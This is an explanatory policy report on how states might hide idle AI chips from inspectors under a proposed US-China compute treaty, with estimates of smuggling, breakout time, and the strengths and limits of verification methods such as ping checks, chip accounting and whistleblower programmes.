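# Covert AI chip stockpiles and breakout from a compute treaty

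## What is a covert chip stockpile, and what does breakout mean?

A covert chip stockpile is a store of AI chips that a state hides from the other parties to a treaty on AI computing power and keeps switched off for later use. For example, a state might report several million chips to inspectors and leave another 100,000 in crates in a warehouse. (These figures are illustrative, and no such treaty exists.) The hidden chips train no forbidden models while they are in storage. When the treaty ends, or on another day the state chooses, technicians start unpacking them. The state's gain depends on how long the unpacking takes and what its rivals can do in the meantime.

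These chips are accelerators, processors that do many simple calculations at once. Developers use them to train AI models, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts its training data well. The same chips later run the finished model for users. Compute means the computing power these chips provide. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

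Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that many developers have used. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, defines the unit by processing performance. Two shipments with the same number of H100-equivalents can still differ in memory and in the networking equipment that lets chips work together on one task. These differences matter for a stockpile because chips need other hardware before they can work as a computer.

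A working AI supercomputer is hard to overlook. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of over 500 systems based on public data, estimates that the leading systems each have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware, and use as much power as a medium-sized city. The same chips use no power while in storage.

### Two proposals for a compute treaty

Two groups of researchers have worked out the idea of a compute treaty in unusual detail. One is the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI thinks that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would probably end in human extinction, and the team wants to stop the attempt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft agreement under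 which the United States and China would lead a coalition and ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low enough to have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively, by estimates the paper cites.

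Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing where the chips are. The coalition would therefore locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. The warehouse would break these rules from the first day, even if nobody ever used the chips in it.

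The limit of 16 chips makes large training runs slow. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If it manages half of that in practice, 16 of them need two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The 100,000 chips in the warehouse, if they worked as a single cluster, would pass 10²⁴ in under six hours. Crossing the legal line would therefore be easy, but of little use by itself, since anyone can already download models trained at that scale. Scher and colleagues expect runs of a given size to yield more capable models as algorithms improve, so crossing it may matter more in ten years than it does today. But a state that wrecks a treaty presumably wants something its rivals lack, and that takes a far larger run.

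The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario of a plan that the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and warns that the opinions there are his own. Under the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move the chips into data centres, or "whitesites", that auditors from the other country can inspect. Big data centres are hard to hide, and chip companies' sales records should lead to most of the remaining hardware. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and it allows for a cheater who hides the other 1.5%.

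Training continues under Plan A. From the early 2030s, both countries together raise a common ceiling on capabilities. They pause in the mid-2030s, when the systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and put those systems to work on making stronger AI safe. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, though Alexander would accept a much later date if the safety work took longer.

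Under Plan A, legal compute keeps growing, so a hidden reserve of 100,000 chips from the treaty's first year becomes an ever smaller fraction of what each side openly owns. The MIRI draft freezes the size of legal training runs, perhaps for decades, so a reserve of old chips could remain large next to anything the treaty allows.

### Where diplomacy stands

No government backs either plan, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The United States and China did agree to a dialogue at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the two sides would meet for it by November. Beijing said it was ready to continue exchanges, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

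The dialogue is mainly about accidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to set up a way to notify each other when an AI system does serious damage, but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. By 11 November the agenda also included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

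Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump told reporters that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the leaders expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

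None of the reported aims involves counting or limiting chips. Washington still restricts China's access to them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again to include chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions have led to smuggling that official records do not capture. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. These chips are not a covert stockpile, since most are presumably in use and no treaty obliges China to report them. But the smuggling shows that a future inspector could not rely on manufacturers' sales records alone to establish who owns which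 chips.

### Breakout time

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear policy, where breakout time usually means the time a state would need, after deciding to go ahead, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include the work of turning the uranium into a usable weapon, which takes longer. The measure is convenient because analysts can calculate it from things that inspectors count, chiefly the number and type of centrifuges and the state's stock of enriched uranium.

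For compute, breakout time runs from the decision to break out to a finished frontier model. Its two main parts are activation, in which the state turns stored chips into a working cluster with power, cooling, networking and people who know how to operate it, and the training run, including any problems that arise during it. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because a bomb requires a fixed amount of uranium, while the value of a trained model depends on what rivals' best model can do when training finishes. A state could therefore complete its breakout on schedule and still have a model that gives it little advantage.

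In May 2025, before it drafted a treaty, MIRI published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an agenda of about 400 research questions. It asks how long an actor would need, from different starting points, to produce AI chips at home, build a data centre or reach a particular level of capability. This is in substance the question of breakout time, which the agenda lists as open. The agenda raises it under a scenario in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Such a threat fails if the project can finish before anyone carries out the sabotage, and the same is true of any other response to a breakout. The response window is the time in which a rival can still respond before it loses its position, and a breakout is dangerous to the extent that it can be completed within that window.

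A state could also break out without hidden chips, by expelling the inspectors and taking over the declared chips on its own territory, which are already in buildings with power and cooling. Nuclear analysts sometimes keep the word "breakout" for this open kind and call the use of secret sites "sneakout". With compute, a state would probably do both, since once it has decided to leave, it has no reason to hold back any chip it can reach. The value of a hidden reserve is therefore the time it saves compared with a breakout on declared chips alone. If the declared chips are numerous and easy to seize, 100,000 more may save very little. A hidden reserve matters more if the treaty has placed the declared chips abroad, or if a rival can destroy them, since the rival knows where every declared chip is but does not know about the hidden ones.

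### Three uses of a reserve

A reserve lets a state choose when to leave the treaty, which is the use that the word "breakout" suggests. The state might wait until its rival is distracted, or until better algorithms have made the stored chips sufficient for a model that would give it a decisive advantage. This plan depends on surprise, and the breakout time must be short because the rival will start responding as soon as it notices.

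A state may also reasonably want insurance against a collapse that someone else causes. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A. He notes that Russia and the United States kept their strategic arms treaties going for decades until the last of them, New START, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if Plan A broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. A government that believed this would value a head start highly, or at least want to avoid being the side without one. A state seeking insurance needs enough chips to keep up, but it doesn't need surprise as a state that plans to leave does.

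Bargaining leverage is a stranger motive because it conflicts with secrecy. To win concessions, such as a faster rise in the treaty's ceiling or a share of the other side's chips, the state has to let its rival believe that it could leave the treaty quickly, and each hint makes an inspection more likely. The state may do best with a rumour that inspectors cannot confirm, an approach some governments have taken with their nuclear programmes.

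All three look the same from outside. Motives can also change after a stockpile is built, since a cautious government may build one as insurance and leave it to a successor with different aims. Rivals would therefore be unwise to assume that a stockpile's purpose is benign.

### Idle chips, secret training and open reserves

An idle reserve differs from covert training, in which a state secretly runs undeclared chips while the treaty is in force. Covert training produces better models and keeps engineers in practice, but it needs electricity, cooling, and staff who could reveal it. An idle reserve gives off far fewer signs, but it produces nothing until it is activated and loses value every year as newer chips come out.

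The distinction matters for reading the estimates behind Plan A. Alexander's second-biggest risk is the 1.5% of compute that inspectors might miss, and he imagines a cheater who spends the whole period using it to train a dangerous military AI. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that this cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate covers chips used while the deal holds. It does not settle how useful the same chips would be if they sat idle until the deal broke down, a case that combines Alexander's two biggest risks. The hidden chips would then have much less time to run, but the restraints on everything else would also be gone.

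An agreed reserve would be the legal counterpart of a covert stockpile. The treaty would let each side store a known number of chips in case the treaty ends, and inspectors could count them and seal the doors. This would suit a state that wants insurance but would be nearly useless to one planning a surprise. Offering a state an agreed reserve might therefore help reveal its motives, because if it refuses and hides chips anyway, insurance becomes a less plausible explanation. But the state might still be hiding chips purely as insurance, if it fears that its rival would bomb a reserve at a known location in a crisis.

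## How many chips could a state hide?

A government could build a hidden reserve by leaving some of the chips it already owns out of its declaration, keeping chips that smugglers have brought in, diverting new ones from the factory, or storing components to assemble later. Most public evidence on these routes comes from evasion of American export controls, which differs in important ways from hiding chips from a treaty's inspectors.

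The size of a reserve has to be judged against a total. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which it puts at roughly 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. This implies that at the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. A reserve of 100,000 would then have been half a percent of the world's compute but 5% of China's. Treaty proposals usually give the hidden amount as a share of the world's compute, which understates the share of its own compute that China would have to set aside. The United States would set aside a smaller share to hide the same number, because its companies own far more chips.

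### Chips bought before the treaty

The simplest method is to buy chips legally and later fail to declare some of them. Chinese companies bought large numbers before export controls tightened, although they bought them to use. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, a few months before the first American restrictions on advanced AI chips. The A100 was then the most advanced AI chip in the world, and only four other companies in China had as many. By Epoch AI's conversion rate, 10,000 A100s are equivalent to only about 3,000 H100s, so such a reserve would be small by current standards.

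Later purchases were larger. The October 2022 controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia legally sold China versions with slower connections for another year. CSIS notes that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, including products other than AI chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the stricter rules of 2023. The Institute for Progress warned in *The H20 Problem* that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock of them.

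The 1.3 million chips would add only about 200,000 H100-equivalents of processing power, at the same conversion rate as China's H20 imports. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

Outsiders have trouble establishing what chips even one well-known company owns. DeepSeek wrote that it trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 chips of the same generation, including at least 10,000 H100s. CSIS points out that DeepSeek could not admit to having H100s in its data centre without admitting a breach of American law, because Nvidia has never been able to sell them legally in China. A treaty would give inspectors access that analysts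 lack, but companies with illegally obtained chips would still have a reason to hide them, whatever their government wanted.

A state could not hide very many chips in small sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in data centres large enough for states to declare. If the same proportion held in China, only about 20,000 of its 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have been outside such data centres. To hide more, a government would have to remove chips from large data centres before inspectors arrived, or never install them there.

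### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are a better starting point for a reserve because the manufacturer's records do not show the final owner. An Nvidia server may be sold legitimately to a company in Southeast Asia and end up in China under another name. Epoch AI estimates how many chips have been smuggled into China in two ways, by following chips that leave legitimate supply chains and by counting sales inside China.

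The diversion method starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, which builds servers, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

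Neither case is settled. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges delivery to China for only $510 million worth of servers, though other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half of the total arrived there. Epoch AI therefore reduces the alleged total to allow for false claims and for chips that never arrived. It then scales the result up for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. It based that median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

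The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. For that year, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for more sales per seller in the spring and summer of 2025, when the H20 ban pushed up demand, and adds chips that buyers imported without going through the market. The median estimate is 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

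The combined estimate, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either of the two estimates it combines. This is partly because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, which it notes narrows the interval and raises the median. Some chips also appear in both sets of evidence. Two earlier estimates are roughly compatible with this one. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 140,000 chips in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its resale method on the same work, so the agreement among the three adds less confidence than agreement among independent estimates would.

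Trade and procurement records show far smaller sums than the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume. The records are more useful for identifying the buyers. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, and they bought the chips within larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. A government could easily tell buyers like these to leave chips out of a declaration.

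### Why smuggled chips are not yet a reserve

Epoch AI does not establish whether the smuggled chips are running or in storage. One reason to think most are running is that resellers in China can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and few companies would pay that for chips they meant to store. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that bans on advanced chips hold his company back, not a lack of money. While chips are this scarce, storing them would keep them from Chinese developers who could use them now.

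Some chips sit idle with traders. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the server listings that gave stock figures offered around 1,200 processors on average. These traders are waiting for customers, however, and can advertise because selling the chips is legal in China.

Without a treaty, a smuggler has to deceive manufacturers and American officials until the goods arrive, and then has little left to hide. Nvidia, for example, required an on-site inspection of one $120 million order to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly, yet Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Under a treaty, a government with a covert stockpile would have to deceive inspectors on its own territory for as long as the treaty lasted, and everyone who had sold it chips would be a potential witness. Epoch AI observes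 that catching a repeat smuggler often exposes earlier shipments too, and the same would apply to a reserve built up through a few suppliers.

However, a government can do things that smugglers cannot, such as ordering companies to hand over chips, storing them on military bases and imprisoning people who talk. A hidden reserve could therefore be larger or smaller than the smuggling estimate.

If the Chinese government had collected all 660,000 chips in the median estimate at the end of 2025, it would have taken a third of the country's compute out of service while American companies kept all of theirs running. The treaty would cover chips in large data centres along with the buildings, however the chips had entered the country. To hide them, a government would have to remove them before inspections began and lose the use of them from then on. It might accept this for a few months if it saw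 a treaty coming, but would be unlikely to do so for years on the chance of one.

### New production and stored components

Diverting chips from the factory should be hard once a treaty is in force. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. A member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team expects that inspectors could track virtually all new chips, using cameras and spot checks that compare component counts at each stage of production. Chips are most likely to escape tracking in China's domestic industry, because the government has the most influence over its own factories.

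A factory could also report working parts as defective. Some dies (the small pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) always fail testing, and a treaty would have to make sure that the rejects were destroyed. Even honestly rejected dies could provide computing power, because a defect often affects only part of a chip. CSIS explains that Nvidia builds spare circuits into its chips and can disable a faulty part by blowing tiny electrical fuses, which leaves a slower but usable chip. The quantities would probably be modest. A factory that made a million H100-equivalents a year and concealed 1% of them would need ten years to build a reserve of 100,000.

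Components stored before the treaty could amount to much more. An accelerator combines one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the dies busy. CSIS reports that Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies.

If each die had about a third of an H100's processing power (an illustrative assumption), two million would amount to nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents, roughly Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Dies cannot become accelerators without memory, so the scarcer of the two limits how many can be built, and some units fail during assembly. The parts also have to go through a specialised packaging plant, which would delay a breakout and give inspectors another place to watch. A treaty that counted only finished accelerators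 would miss a stock of unassembled parts.

Huawei's purchases are the closest thing to a precedent for gathering components in secret. Huawei apparently wanted to keep making chips for customers, so many of the parts have presumably gone into products by now. Neither Epoch AI's list of cases nor the three pathways C4ADS maps include a government storing finished accelerators for breakout. This is weak evidence that no government is doing so, because both organisations mainly trace how chips reach buyers, and it is hard to see what buyers then store. But governments have had little reason to start, because no treaty exists to break out of and idle chips are expensive.

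### Estimates of what would escape a treaty

Two groups have directly estimated how many chips would escape a treaty's inspectors. The MIRI team member quoted above guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, but stresses that nobody knows. His guess includes chips hidden before the agreement and gaming processors bought in bulk and modified for AI, though he thinks inspectors would probably notice the modified processors. He expects the number to fall as chips break down with use, but this argument applies less well to chips in storage.

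The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute at the start of the deal without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. That range is an 80% confidence interval, and the median is roughly 0.5%. The estimate assumes that a competent Chinese effort begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side of Plan A competently. One of the plan's contributors thinks a covert American project could obtain about as much, but the group has analysed that case less closely.

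The word "unambiguous" means that the diversion would still count as a success if Washington had strong suspicions, or several clues that fell short of proof. The one-year head start is an assumption. A government that expected a treaty earlier could prepare for longer, and a sudden agreement after an AI disaster might leave almost no time. The project's members report differing intuitions about covert projects and say more research could substantially improve the analysis.

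The 1.5% of chips that Astral Codex Ten describes as untraced is slightly above the top of this interval and three times the median. Alexander's cheater therefore needs more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage even with a larger share of chips than the project expects a competent cheater to have. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. Its share is 0.25%, half the median. Discussions of the plan have also used 1.5 million, which ignores the chance that someone detects the project.

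The MIRI guess is a number of chips and the AI Futures estimate is a percentage, so how they compare depends on when the treaty begins. Half a percent of the world's compute was about 110,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well inside the MIRI range. In the 2029 scenario it would be a million, twice the top of that range. At a constant percentage, each year of delay would allow a larger hidden reserve. The number of chips matters most for an early breakout, because it determines how quickly a state could train a model of a given size, while the share of the world's compute matters more if the treaty collapses and everyone starts racing again.

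### A range for the calculations

The calculations that follow use three reserve sizes, which cover most of these estimates. The low case is 100,000 H100-equivalents, close to the AI Futures median for a treaty that had begun at the end of 2025. The middle case is 500,000, the top of the MIRI range and the amount in the *AI 2040* scenario. The high case is 1.5 million, the estimate that does not account for detection. Reserves below 100,000 are possible, and may be likely if inspections work well, but they would be smaller than today's leading AI supercomputers.

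| Hidden reserve (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's compute, end of 2025 | Share of world compute, end of 2025 | Share of China's compute, start of 2029 | Share of world compute, start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 500,000 | 25% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.25% |
| 1.5 million | 75% | 7% | 8% | 0.75% |

The 2025 shares use the totals implied by Epoch AI's estimates, 2 million H100-equivalents for China and 22 million for the world. The 2029 shares use the *AI 2040* scenario's world total of 200 million and assume that China still has about 9% of it, or 18 million. China's percentage could rise if its factories expand or fall if export controls work better.

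The high case is plausible only if the treaty comes late. Hiding 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have meant withdrawing three-quarters of China's compute, and its AI companies would have noticed. By 2029, under these assumptions, hiding the same number would mean withdrawing a twelfth of China's compute.

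## Could inspectors find chips that are switched off?

A chip in a crate uses no electricity, gives off no heat and sends no data, so inspectors who watch for activity would not detect a hidden reserve until its owner began switching it on. Before then, an informant might tell them about it. Otherwise they would have to add up every chip made and sold and compare the total with the chips they had seen to find out whether any were missing.

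*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scheme for checking an AI agreement through six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use attached devices that either intercept the data the chips exchange or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In a full version, each layer could verify compliance without the others.

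The scheme covers hidden hardware as well as forbidden training, so inspectors would have to establish that nobody has a secret data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors watch declared data centres closely, the weakest part may be the search for undeclared chips.

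### Methods that detect activity

Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by checking for unusual demand on the electricity grid or for waste heat, but an idle reserve causes neither. Running at full power, 100,000 H100s need at least 70 megawatts, before counting the cooling and the rest of the servers. Inspectors could also use power sensors, but they would attach them only to declared chips. The sensors would let them estimate how much computing those chips had done and compare it with the work the operator reported. If the chips used more power than that work needed, it would suggest an undeclared training run.

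Satellite images are good for spotting new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they would show little of a reserve in storage. Packed eight to a server, 100,000 chips make 12,500 servers, which would fit in one ordinary warehouse. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise conclude that satellites and intelligence operations can reveal in broad terms what a state has invested in compute and power, but not reliably what it computes.

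Network monitoring has the same limitation, because the devices that intercept data would also be in declared data centres, but outsiders can sometimes find other chips over the internet. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding more than 12,000 Nvidia processors worldwide through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 4,724 of them had internet addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 B300s, a restricted model. Lava cautioned that an address does not prove where a chip is.

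Lava found that nearly 60% of the processors in its full sample were idle, so outsiders can detect an idle chip if it has power and a network connection. With so many chips idle, inspectors probably could not treat idleness as suspicious in itself, although Lava does not claim that its sample represents the industry.

Manufacturers could also build chips that log each job by signing a certificate that identifies the code and data used. These logs would not help inspectors find a warehouse of unused chips, because a chip that has never run has an empty log. If inspectors found the warehouse another way, the logs might show whether the owner had only stored the chips or had already trained models on them. This assumes that the security features work, and Baker and colleagues doubt that those in current chips would withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities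 discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology.

A more ambitious version would lock chips so that they slowed down or stopped unless they regularly received approval. Inspectors would not have to find hidden chips with such a lock, because the chips would soon become useless once switched on. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to propose a law in 2027 that would make advanced chips verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But a reserve would probably consist mostly of chips the state owned before the treaty, which would have no lock. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing even 4 million H100s with secure chips would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

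### Location checks and chips that do not respond

Most research on locating chips aims to help the United States enforce its export controls. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of the available methods. Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

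The study compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, software that tracks a company's inventory, and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping checks, a type of geolocation, met all four of its criteria at the time, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any of them.

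In a ping check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because ordinary network delays could explain it. The check is therefore better at confirming a chip is where it should be than at finding a missing one.

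Feldgoise said that ping checks have serious limitations, and he recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases. A stockpiled chip can reply to a ping only if it has power and a connection. When a registered chip doesn't reply, inspectors don't learn where it is, and many honestly owned chips also don't reply because they are broken, waiting for installation or in a data centre that its operator keeps off the internet.

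A missed reply is useful only if the treaty obliges someone to explain it. The rules might, for example, require the owner to show inspectors any chip that had missed several checks. Ping checks would then reduce the number of visits. If 98% of 10 million registered chips replied (an illustrative figure), inspectors would have to look for only the other 200,000. Ping checks would not reveal unregistered chips, because inspectors would not be expecting replies from them.

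CSET's cost comparison probably favours ping checks more than a comparison made for a treaty would. A smuggler's customers usually want to use the chips, so they will switch them on sooner or later. The owner of a reserve may leave them off for years, and of the two methods, only physical inspections could find them during that time.

Ping checks also depend on a secret key stored in the chip, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore suggest identifying chips by small differences in their hardware. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of the chips it had seen before, but only in small tests. If the method works at scale, inspectors could be more certain that the chip in front of them is the one on the register.

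Few chips are subject to location checks so far. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million such processors in 2023. The proposed Chip Security Act would make American chipmakers track the location of their advanced processors. Several lawmakers want to attach such proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

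### Counting every chip

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to detect, and a cheater will have less need for a large one as developers get better at training one model across several sites. As in the later MIRI draft, inspectors would locate the chips once and then keep them under watch. Physical inspections could begin immediately because they need access to data centres but no new technology.

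Inspectors can count only the chips they can see, so they would detect a hidden reserve mainly by finding fewer chips than a country should have. To calculate the expected number, they would first use production records to find how many chips each factory had made. They would then use the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors to work out how many had gone to each country. Finally, they would subtract the chips that had since left the country and those they knew to have been destroyed.

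| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered to the state, from production and sales records | 10,400,000 |
| Later exported, with confirmation from the new owner | −250,000 |
| Destroyed, with proof | −150,000 |
| Chips that should be in the country | 10,000,000 |
| Declared chips that inspectors counted | 9,900,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 100,000 |

The difference is 1% of the fleet, which equals the low case for a hidden reserve. It could mean that 100,000 chips are sitting in a warehouse, or that the records are wrong by 1% and no chips are missing. A difference of zero would not be conclusive either, because the accounts would balance if the production records had left out the same 100,000 chips that the state was hiding. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with uranium and plutonium. They call the difference "material unaccounted for", and in a large plant it is rarely zero even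 when nobody has taken anything.

Random clerical mistakes are unlikely to produce a gap this large. Suppose clerks made 100,000 mistakes, each as likely to add a chip to the records as to remove one. Most would cancel out, and the total would typically be off by only a few hundred chips. An error of 100,000 usually has a systematic cause, such as a large shipment that two companies both recorded or a reseller's warehouse missing from the inventory. Inspectors can look for an error of that kind and correct it.

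Serial numbers would let inspectors check individual chips as well as totals. Baker and colleagues propose verifying the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. If 1% of the chips on a register were missing and inspectors asked to see *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one of those chosen would be missing is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% for 300 chips. If 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need to ask for about 3,000 chips to have the same chance. These checks would show that chips were missing, but not whether the owner had hidden or lost them.

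Smuggling also makes it hard to work out who has the missing chips. Inspectors could tell from a chip's serial number that it was missing from the world's accounts, but not know which state to ask about it. They would have this problem with Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors.

### People who know

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can reveal a chip whether or not it is running. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, partly because both have strong precedent. Baker and colleagues are less certain. They think the success of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a cheater has and how loyal they are, and the success of interviews depends on whether those accomplices can lie without being caught.

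An idle reserve needs fewer accomplices than covert training. If each person who knew about it had a 0.5% chance per year of telling the other side, a secret among 20 people would have about a 10% chance of getting out in a year and a 63% chance over ten years. Among 200 people, the chance would be 63% in the first year. The 0.5% is an assumption, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent. A government that chose its people carefully and threatened their families might keep the secret much better. Those measures would also weaken all three of the layers that rely on people, so the layers are less independent here than they look.

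Intelligence agencies can also study paperwork while the chips are in crates, much as C4ADS did when it traced the corporate owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

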